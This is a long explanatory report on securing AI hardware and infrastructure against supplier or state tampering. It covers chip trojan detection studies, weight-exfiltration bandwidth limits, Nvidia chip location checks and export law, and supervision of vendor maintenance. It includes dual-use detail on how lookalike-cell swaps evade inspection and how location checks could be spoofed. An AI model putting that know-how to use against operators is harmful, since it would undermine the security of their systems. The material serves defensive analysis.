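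In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested how well the method works on chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They could not alter the finished chips, so a colleague changed the design files instead, and the others searched for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were. Software compared thousands of images of the chips with the files, one standard cell (a small ready-made circuit that performs a logical operation) at a time. It found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

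The team hoped that better microscopes and cleaner rooms would close the gap. Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images in 2026 and found that part of the problem lay in the cells themselves. They combined images of 50 examples of each type of cell to remove dust and blur, then compared the positions of the vertical metal connections, which appear as bright dots. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none, though some pairs came close. Most of the matching pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal unchanged and one that reverses it.

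To show the danger, the researchers changed the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping just two cells in the 28-nanometre version let any program do things that only the operating system should be able to do. They did not manufacture the chip, and they acknowledge that the change would be obvious as soon as a program tried something forbidden. A trojan that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swaps, giving an inspector more to find.

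The new comparison method found all the changes in the original test, including the three the first team had missed, but it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip. A designer can remove the lookalikes by avoiding nine types of cell, though an operator can only ask its supplier to do this. In the 28-nanometre processor, avoiding those cells added 0.013 percent to the chip's area.

The methods are hard to apply to AI chips. Current accelerators have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they tested only four cell libraries. Baker and colleagues proposed taking apart a random sample of chips to check for trojans. They note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and that a laboratory could save time by examining different layers on different copies, though this would cost more.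 The 2026 findings make this proposal look less reliable, because even a careful examination would miss some swaps. An ordinary buyer also lacks the design files that the Bochum team had, so it can compare its chips only with one another, which works if some of them are clean.

### How many machines to inspect

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 server boards, 10 of which someone altered on the way, and inspects a random sample. The chance of finding at least one altered board is:

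chance of detection = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

N is the number of boards delivered, K the number altered and n the number inspected, and C(N, n) is the number of possible samples of n boards from N. The fraction is the chance that every board in the sample is unaltered. Inspecting 50 boards gives the operator about a 40 percent chance of finding an altered one, and inspecting about 205 raises that chance to 90 percent.

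| Altered boards among 1,000 | Chance of finding one with 50 inspections | Inspections needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 900 |
| 10 | 40% | about 205 |
| 100 | over 99% | 22 |

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises an altered board. If inspectors miss half of them, the chance of finding one in 50 inspections falls from 40 to about 22 percent. The operator must also choose the boards itself, at random, because a dishonest supplier would pick unaltered ones.

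Sampling therefore works best against an attacker who tampers with many machines. An attacker who tampers with only one server will probably go undetected unless the operator inspects nearly all of them. A program can compare firmware hashes on all 1,000 machines, but inspection methods that destroy what they examine can't be used on that scale. At the 2023 price of $30,000 that Baker and colleagues cite for an Nvidia H100 accelerator, taking apart 205 of them would cost more than $6 million in chips alone.

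Sampling more chips does not help when the trojan is in the design or in the master pattern from which the foundry prints every copy. All 1,000 chips then contain it, so the inspector has no clean chip for comparison. If the designer is responsible, the design files and reference values will also match the chip. Someone would have to understand the circuit well enough to recognize that part of it should not be there. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking that a chip matches its design, and it would require the designer to disclose much of its intellectual property.

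### Britain's attempt to verify Huawei

Britain came closer than most countries to getting that kind of disclosure from a foreign supplier. Its phone companies had bought a lot of Huawei equipment, and in 2010 the Chinese company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where security staff could examine Huawei's products and source code. The centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to a company that Huawei indirectly owns, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The government-led oversight board reported each year on whether the arrangement was working.

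The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance".

Much of the trouble was in matching the source code to the software on the equipment. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The centre's staff could read the source code, but the phone networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled elsewhere. To check that the two matched, the staff needed to compile the code themselves and get the same binary. That works only if builds are repeatable, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Ordinary builds often differ in trivial ways, for instance because the compiler adds the date, and an inspector cannot easily tell these harmless differences from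 a hidden change.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country, so that HCSEC could routinely match installed binaries to the source code it held. ITPro's *UK gov* reported that the board had warned that Huawei had not yet made the necessary changes to its wider development process. BetaNews reported that in 2019 the NCSC still saw no "end-to-end integrity" in the products as delivered and had limited confidence that Huawei understood what any given build contained.

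Li and Soo reported that the board's 2019 findings blamed the defects on Huawei's failure to fix security flaws and ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. The board did not accuse Huawei of planting backdoors. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) nevertheless called the findings the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security that any national government had yet made. Bad engineering makes espionage harder to rule out, because a deliberate flaw can look just like one of the many accidental ones.

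The next report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* reported that Huawei eventually committed to matching binaries for all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, after US sanctions disrupted the company's chip supply.

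The centre was still useful. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the board as saying that evaluations kept finding "a significant number" of individual vulnerabilities, which Huawei could then fix. But the centre could not establish that the code it had examined was the code in the network, even after years of work with a supplier that had strong commercial reasons to cooperate.

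Buyers of AI hardware typically receive firmware as a signed binary with no source code. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. A government or a group of banks might have enough buying power to demand a centre like the one in Banbury. If so, it should ask for repeatable builds at the start, because reading source code is far less useful without them.

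Open-source firmware, such as OpenBMC for management controllers, avoids some of the difficulty because operators can compile it themselves. But signed boot may reject an operator's own build unless the server maker lets the operator install its own key, and the chip that runs the firmware is still closed.

### Using equipment that nobody can verify

An operator that cannot rule out a trojan can still make one less useful to an attacker. Some trojans leak data and others wait for a command, so the operator can block or restrict the routes by which data could leave and commands could arrive.

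Isolation is the strictest limit. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues would allow no outside network connections for the systems that develop and run the most sensitive models. The weights would stay in a single building, on machines that run only approved and signed code. This would make the systems harder to operate, because suppliers could not provide remote support and all data from outside would have to pass through screening. They are also unsure whether a developer could still train a model across several sites.

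A hospital or a bank could restrict only its management controllers, by putting them on a separate network with no route to the internet and stopping them from contacting one another. Eclypsium warns that an intruder who takes over one controller could spread to others on the same network and force thousands of servers to restart continually. The main drawback is inconvenience, because administrators have to connect through a guarded machine.

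Isolation does not stop a trojan triggered by a built-in timer or a phrase in a prompt. It makes a coordinated attack harder, because an outsider cannot easily signal many disconnected machines at once. Equipment can also leak information through radio emissions or the wiring, so the most secure sites shield whole rooms.

A one-way link, or data diode, is a less drastic option. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back. An operator can use one to bring updates in, or to send logs out to a machine that an intruder cannot reach. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it may need to send everything more than once. A single diode cannot carry an AI service, because the service must both receive questions and return answers.

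An operator can instead limit how fast data leaves. This suits AI because weights are very large and written answers are small. The time needed to steal a file is:

time to leave = size of the file in bits ÷ outbound speed in bits per second

Copying one terabyte of model weights (8 trillion bits) over a link limited to 1 megabit per second would take about 93 days, even if the link carried nothing else. A thief who used only a tenth of the link to avoid notice would need more than two and a half years. The same link can carry about 20,000 English words a second, enough for many users. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar bandwidth limit around a group of 128 chips, which could exchange data quickly among themselves but send out little more than text. They think minor changes to existing technology would be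 enough to build it.

A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The device that enforces it must be one the suspect servers cannot reprogram, preferably from a different supplier. Close monitoring inside the system is much harder. Baker and colleagues consider tapping the connections between servers, each of which can carry 100 gigabytes a second. A recorder on one connection would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples.

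Thiergart and colleagues note that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output. A smaller, 70-gigabyte model would take six and a half days to copy out at the same speed, and a service that produces video would need a much faster link. The limit also does very little to protect prompts, since a 100-kilobyte patient record could be sent out in less than a second.

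None of these measures would show that a chip was giving wrong answers. To check for that, an operator can record each question with the model version and settings, then choose a random sample afterwards and rerun it on another maker's chips. If an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip give clearly different answers, one of them is faulty or something went wrong in the comparison.

The idea comes from research on how rival states might check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". An operator has an easier task because it owns both sets of machines and doesn't need to keep the data secret from another party.

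Getting two chips to produce exactly the same output takes some work. A language model usually makes random choices as it writes, so the operator has to save the starting number, or seed, that produced them. Some models process a question differently depending on which other questions arrived at the same moment, and the operator then has to repeat the whole batch. Chips also round their results after each step, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Converting the model to whole-number arithmetic largely avoids this rounding problem. Baker and colleagues consider exact repetition feasible. Accepting a close match would save effort, but a trojan could then make small changes without being detected.

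Recomputing a sample of answers catches frequent errors but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a system gives a million answers and a trojan changes 10 of them. If the operator repeats a random 1 percent, it has about a 10 percent chance of catching any of the changed answers. If the trojan changes 1,000 answers, the operator is almost certain to notice. A bank could therefore repeat every decision about a very large payment and only a small sample of the rest.

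Repeating 1 percent of the work adds little to the computing bill, but the operator also needs a second type of chip and engineers who can adapt the software to it. The operator could simulate the suspect chip in software instead of buying a second type, but one specialist told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so an hour's work would take more than a year.

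Chips from the two makers could still give the same wrong answer. TSMC manufactures chips for both Nvidia and AMD, and a foundry that altered both could make their errors match, though this would be far harder than altering one. More plausibly, someone may have tampered with the model's weights before the operator downloaded them, and then both chips would produce the same bad answer. Comparing answers would also miss a trojan that only copies data, because it would leave every answer correct.

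## Location tracking and the fear of remote shutdown in AI chips

Foreign buyers of American AI chips also worry that the maker might deliberately include functions that could let it, or the US government through it, locate a chip and switch it off. Locating a chip and disabling it are separate abilities, though public arguments often treat them as one.

### The H20 dispute

China's government made the accusation openly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration had blocked sales of the chip in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulators demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". They said Nvidia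 had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips.

The regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as evidence. They also mentioned a call by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but a proposal for future chips does not show that a chip already on sale has them. The claim about tracking had better support than the claim about shutdown. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once worked as a physicist and designed chips, had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed.

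Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In December 2025 it added that the chips contain no kill switches or hardware tracking technology. That wording does not rule out tracking by software, which the company was developing at the time.

Later in 2025 Chinese officials reportedly told data centres built with state money to use domestic AI chips instead of foreign ones. Fear of a backdoor may have been only part of the reason, because China was also trying to build up its own chip makers. In January 2026 the US agreed to consider sales to China of a faster Nvidia chip, the H200, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first tested the product's performance and security, according to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that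 runs export controls. Buyers already worried about interception during shipping are unlikely to welcome this testing, because it gives an American laboratory access to the product before delivery.

### How signal delay can show where a chip is

American officials want to track chips because smugglers take them to China. A shell company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on and disappears. Nobody knows how many chips take this route. According to Infobae, Nvidia has called the amount "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power China already has. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

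Satellite positioning would be the obvious way to find them, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that measures delay instead. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which should be a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, using the same ability that lets it sign an attestation, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

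maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. At the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, the signal could have travelled 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light.

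The method can show that a chip is near a landmark server but not that it is far away. Busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's signing time lengthen the delay, and the owner can add more on purpose, but nobody can shorten it below the physical minimum. A quick reply to a server in Singapore is therefore good evidence that the chip is in or around Singapore, while a slow one might mean that it is in Shenzhen or only that the network was busy. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply.

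Whether a location check is precise enough depends on the distance to the place it must rule out. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a chip that replies to a landmark there within about 13 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the mainland. A data centre 150 km from the Chinese border is much harder to check, because even with a landmark beside it, the reply would have to arrive within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip spends signing. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives the accuracy of such checks as about 50 miles, or 80 km. With a single landmark, that would require a round trip of about half a millisecond at the speed of light, which seems optimistic unless the verifier knows the exact signing time and can subtract it.

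The cost would be modest. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks.

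A successful check shows that something holding the chip's key is within a certain distance of the landmark. If a smuggler could extract the key, a cheap computer near the landmark could answer while the chip worked in another country. Each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to extract every one, and makers design the chips to prevent this. Disconnecting the chip would be far easier. A chip in a crate, a warehouse or an isolated network cannot reply, and these cases look the same from the landmark.

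A chip's location does not show who is using it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on where a chip is from checks on who has access to it and what they do with it. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location test even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that signal checks backed by physical inspections would be the best approach. They would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. But CSET also found significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommended that a third party certified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) run the landmark servers. That might reassure a buyer who distrusts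 Nvidia, but it wouldn't reassure one who distrusts the US government, since BIS is a US agency.

Some operators already use the same technique, timing signals to check that their data is in the country where it should be, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A German bank that pays for machines in Frankfurt could use it to test its cloud provider's claim that the machines are there.

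### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, the software it announced in December 2025, as a maintenance tool. A data centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains accelerators. The agent collects telemetry such as power use, temperature, errors, software configuration and how busy each chip is. It sends this data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the operator can view it on a dashboard. The service is free, and Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026.

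Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings, and it has published the source code so that customers can check. It also says it collects only machine data, so prompts and model weights should not leave the customer's systems. The readings could still be sensitive. The CAIS Action Fund, which wants tracking, acknowledges that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. An operator that competes with Nvidia's other customers might not want Nvidia to know when it is training or how many of its chips are idle.

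Once a day or on demand, the agent also collects an attestation from each chip and sends it to another Nvidia service, which compares it with Nvidia's own reference values and reports a pass or a fail. Like a comparison of firmware hashes, this check should detect firmware that an intruder has altered, but not a function that Nvidia included itself.

Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, which include the H100, H200 and H20, Nvidia depends on what the agent reports. Because the agent's source code is public, a dishonest owner could alter the program to send false readings. Attestation makes it much harder to fake a chip's identity, but a genuine chip can still be in the wrong country.

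According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. How the tool finds the location is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes software that combines readings from the chips with network delays.

The service was optional at first. During 2026 Nvidia reportedly began to require it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for some "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. They will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip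 export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor the exact method of checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for providers that refuse. The tool covers more than 100,000 accelerators, but smugglers may have taken even more than it covers to China in 2024.

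The announcement does not require hospitals or banks with their own machines to install the agent, because they are not neoclouds. But if they rent from a European neocloud, Nvidia's software may soon be running on the servers that run their models.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may soon make some of this law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that someone could reliably verify whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination.

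The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The department could accept regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, or signal checks. The audit option matters to an operator that keeps its AI servers off the internet, because an audit does not require a network connection. But Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text uses the word "periodic" and not "random", so a dishonest owner might have time to bring chips back before the auditors arrive. Chip makers would also have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted.

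The bill's supporters stress that it does not require kill switches. Under a clause quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. The clause prevents officials from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a maker from building one or Congress from requiring one in another law. The campaign group therefore overstates the clause when it says the bill forbids such functions. The committee's version also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported, so more requirements could follow.

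Shao (2026) argues in a law journal that the Act's ambiguous wording and weak enforcement could defeat its purpose and harm American chip makers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds nevertheless makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain.

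Support for the bill grew in November 2026, after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, a Bloomberg report published in The Business Times. Negotiators had made few changes to the chip bill but had not yet released the final text. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

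### Proposals that would let someone refuse permission

A location check only reports where a chip is. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to run an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. An earlier version of his plan would have prevented unlicensed chips from starting up.

Such a system may have nearly the same effect as a kill switch, although supporters could say it contains none because nobody sends the chip a command to stop. If the licence expires every month, the issuing authority can stop the chip by not renewing it, and a fault in the licensing service could stop thousands of machines whose owners had done nothing wrong. A permanent licence would be much less dangerous to a lawful buyer, but it would do less to prevent smuggling after the sale. For an operator reading the bill,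 the first things to check are therefore how long a licence lasts, who renews it and what the chip does if no renewal comes.

Researchers have worked on related designs called hardware-enabled guarantees. In one, the chip counts its calculations and needs a newly signed licence when it reaches a limit, so it does not need a permanent internet connection. Another puts a tamper-resistant processor beside the accelerator to check that the work follows agreed rules. In principle, several governments could share control of the rules so that none could change them alone. That would answer part of the foreign buyer's objection, but these designs are still research proposals and no such chip is for sale.

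The US has meanwhile extended its control over chips abroad without changing the chips. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip speed. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, whoever the customers are, unless the buyer is American and the exporter files monthly reports.

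The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already owns. If their use changes so that a restricted company gets more than the permitted amount, the owner needs new permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that foreign data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers, and that those withholding this information may lose their supply until the exporter resolves the doubt.

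A Brazilian or Malaysian data centre may therefore have to answer questions from Washington about customers who have never dealt with an American company. Location data would not help it answer them. If US officials want to enforce the rule closely, they will probably ask who rents the chips and how much they use, and a tool that already reports how busy each chip is would be a convenient first source.

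### Does tracking make shutdown more likely?

The case for verifying chips' locations is fairly strong. Export controls do little if nobody can check where the chips end up, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff to visit every buyer. Honest buyers might also benefit, because a government that can trace chips has less reason to refuse sales to whole regions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China, so the owner would control the check.

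Transformer reported that Nvidia saw worries about tracking and backdoors as the same problem, a lack of trust among foreign buyers that could reduce its sales. Some of those buyers might turn to Huawei. Advocates of location checks reply that a check cannot read a customer's data or stop a chip. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's argument that software features "controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". That defence was stronger when Fleet Intelligence was optional. A neocloud can still read the agent's code, but leaving the agent out now risks harming its relationship with its main supplier.

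Advocates of location checks are right that a server gains no control over a chip by sending it a number and timing the reply. But the chip's maker could put a shutdown function into an ordinary firmware update with or without location checks, so banning them would not reduce that risk.

The political worry is harder to dismiss because Nvidia went from offering a tool to requiring it of some customers in less than a year, and a member of Congress already plans to add licences. Tracking would also give the US government a list of targets, making it easier to carry out an order against one country's data centres. But US officials have good reasons not to want a working kill switch. It would severely damage Nvidia's foreign sales, and anyone who stole the means to operate it could disable American allies' hospitals and banks as easily as Chinese laboratories.

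For most operators in countries friendly to the US, the location check seems to disclose little, and the update channel deserves more attention. A Chinese company, or a European defence ministry planning for a break with Washington, should assume that remote shutdown is possible, even though nobody has shown that it exists. A hosted model like Claude Fable 5 is much easier to cut off than a chip in a customer's building, but its suspension makes it hard to say that the US would never deny technology to foreign users who depend on it.

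### What an operator abroad can do

An operator that has a choice can leave Fleet Intelligence off and monitor its chips with local tools. One that needs the service, or must accept it, should read the agent's source code, then compile and install its own copy. The operator then knows that the code it read is the code it runs, which the British could not confirm when they reviewed Huawei's code. It should compare each new version with the last before installing it. These checks do not reveal what the chip's own firmware does.

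The next step is to check what data the agent actually sends off site. Engineers can have the agent write sample output to a local file and compare it with the published list of readings. They should also monitor the real traffic for several weeks, including after a fault or an update, because error reports often contain more data than routine ones. The traffic will be encrypted, but an operator that compiles its own copy of the agent can add a few lines of code to record each message just before encryption.

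A firewall can block all outgoing connections from the server except those to the few Nvidia addresses that the agent needs. Routine readings should be small and regular, so a sudden increase is worth investigating. The operator can also cut the connection for two weeks and run its normal work to find out, before any dispute, whether the chips slow down or stop without contact with the maker. Moving the clock forward on a spare server may reveal a longer time limit, though not if the chip keeps its own time. Chips that pass these tests could still respond to a shutdown command that nobody has sent yet.

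The contract should list the readings the agent may send, specify who may see them and for how long, and bar Nvidia from sending any commands back. It should also require Nvidia, as far as the law allows, to give notice before it adds a new reading or passes data to a government, and specify whether the operator loses its warranty or updates if it refuses a new version. A small neocloud has little power to insist on these terms, but it can at least get the current list in writing. Its customers usually have no contract with Nvidia, so they should ask the neocloud for that list and a promise to pass on any changes.

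## Controlling what maintenance staff and updates can reach

Nvidia says that its monitoring agent only reads data. But most maintenance, such as repairs and updates, requires changing the server. An operator that refused all such access would soon have broken and insecure machines, but it can limit who gets access, for how long, and to which parts of the system.

### How suppliers get in

In a remote support session, the supplier's engineer logs in over the internet, or shares a screen with one of the operator's staff and tells them what to type. An engineer who comes on site to replace a part can also plug in a laptop, and may leave with a failed disk that still holds prompts or model weights. Many operators pay a little extra to keep failed disks and destroy them.

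Baseboard management controllers are another route into a server. Even without the flaws described earlier, anyone with a controller's password can restart the server or load a different operating system. The server's ordinary logs may not record this, so the operator has to collect the controller's logs too.

Suppliers also ask for crash dumps, copies of a machine's memory from the moment a program failed. A dump from a server running a model could contain a patient's record, a password or part of the weights. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft first thought the hackers had found the key in a crash dump, but later said it had found no dump containing the key. An operator can set its programs to leave memory contents out of error reports, and send a full dump only after a named person has approved it.

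Automatic updates let a supplier change thousands of machines without anyone logging in. With a hosted model, the supplier can change the model on its own machines without entering the operator's system.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle the data, which was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft had a large foreign workforce, so it placed Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, between the engineers and the systems.

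When something needed repair, an engineer in China took on the job through an online ticket and met an escort in a Teams call. The engineer briefly described the work, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. At Insight Global, one of Microsoft's contractors, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. An Insight Global job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a secret-level clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable.

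Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He thought such a script could damage only a limited range of systems. One current escort expected someone to catch a malicious update eventually, but could not say whether that would happen before it did harm.

Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that requests went through an internal review process called Lockbox. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, pointed to the audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica documented a weak safeguard on very sensitive systems, but nobody has shown publicly that an engineer used the arrangement to spy or to cause damage.

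The Defense Department knew little about the arrangement. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, but the security plan it gave the department in 2025 did not mention China or foreign engineers, according to a copy obtained by ProPublica. In 2024 a former contractor, Tom Schiller, warned a department hotline and several members of Congress. An inspector general's office interviewed him, passed the matter to managers and closed the case.

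Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the department's systems within days of the report. In August 2025 the Pentagon sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered a third-party audit covering the code, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. New rules in September required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they were giving others access to. Logs had to identify the escort and the engineer, give their countries of origin, and list the commands they ran and the settings they changed, ProPublica reported.

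In December 2025 Congress wrote part of this into law, barring people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The Pentagon did not tell ProPublica what had happened with its audit or its investigation into the engineers. The September rules are looser than the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had suggested. He wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain the systems, but the rules still allow engineers from countries the US does not consider adversaries. Microsoft declined to say whether it would keep using escorts, but confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for other government agencies.

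Excluding Chinese engineers reduces the chance that Beijing could order one of them to do something, but it does not improve the escorts' ability to read scripts. Supervision fails when the supervisor knows less than the person supervised, and a security clearance does not close that gap. NIST's guidance on maintenance had already called for "technically qualified" escorts. Indy Crowley, who presented the escort idea to officials for Microsoft, said the department had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, but that the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive.

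Erickson said that when a cloud service itself breaks, only the people who work on it know enough to fix it. If that is right, nobody outside the supplier is competent to review some repairs, and the operator has to limit what the engineer can reach instead of relying on review.

### A support session, step by step

Suppose the health authority in the earlier invented example runs its own servers, and one accelerator keeps failing. The server maker has no standing access, meaning its engineers have no working account between jobs. An engineer must request access, giving their name, the country they are working from, the server, the fault and the changes they expect to make. Someone at the authority checks that the request matches a fault the authority reported, then approves or refuses it.

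Approval creates a temporary account that works on one server and expires after two hours. Before the session starts, the authority moves the model to another machine and clears any patient records from the faulty one. The engineer connects through a gateway, which is a computer that the authority controls. The gateway records every command and the server's response, and sends these records to a separate store that the engineer cannot alter.

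If the maker's accounts worked only during 30 two-hour sessions a year, they would be active for 60 hours, compared with 8,760 for a permanent account. This would cut the time in which a thief could use a stolen password by more than 99 percent. It would help much less against a dishonest engineer, who may need only one session.

To guard against a dishonest engineer, the authority needs a local reviewer who reads each command before it runs and can explain what it will do. A reviewer who does not understand a script should refuse it until the engineer has explained it, or run it first on a spare server that holds no real data. For routine jobs, a specialist can check a short list of commands in advance, and the gateway can block everything else. These checks make repairs slower and more expensive. Hospitals in the same region could share one specialist, since none is likely to have enough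 work for its own.

Recording is a weaker safeguard. Erickson said that escorting did not stop a bad act but allowed for "a recording and a witness". Investigators can use a recording to work out what happened and which machines to rebuild, but they cannot restore a patient's privacy.

The authority keeps an emergency account for faults that cannot wait for approval, and stores its password in a sealed envelope or a digital safe. Opening the safe sends an alert to someone outside the technical team. After each use, the authority changes the password, and a reviewer goes through the session the next working day. Staff under pressure will be tempted to use the account for ordinary work, so the authority should count how often they use it.

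### How the large clouds restrict their own staff

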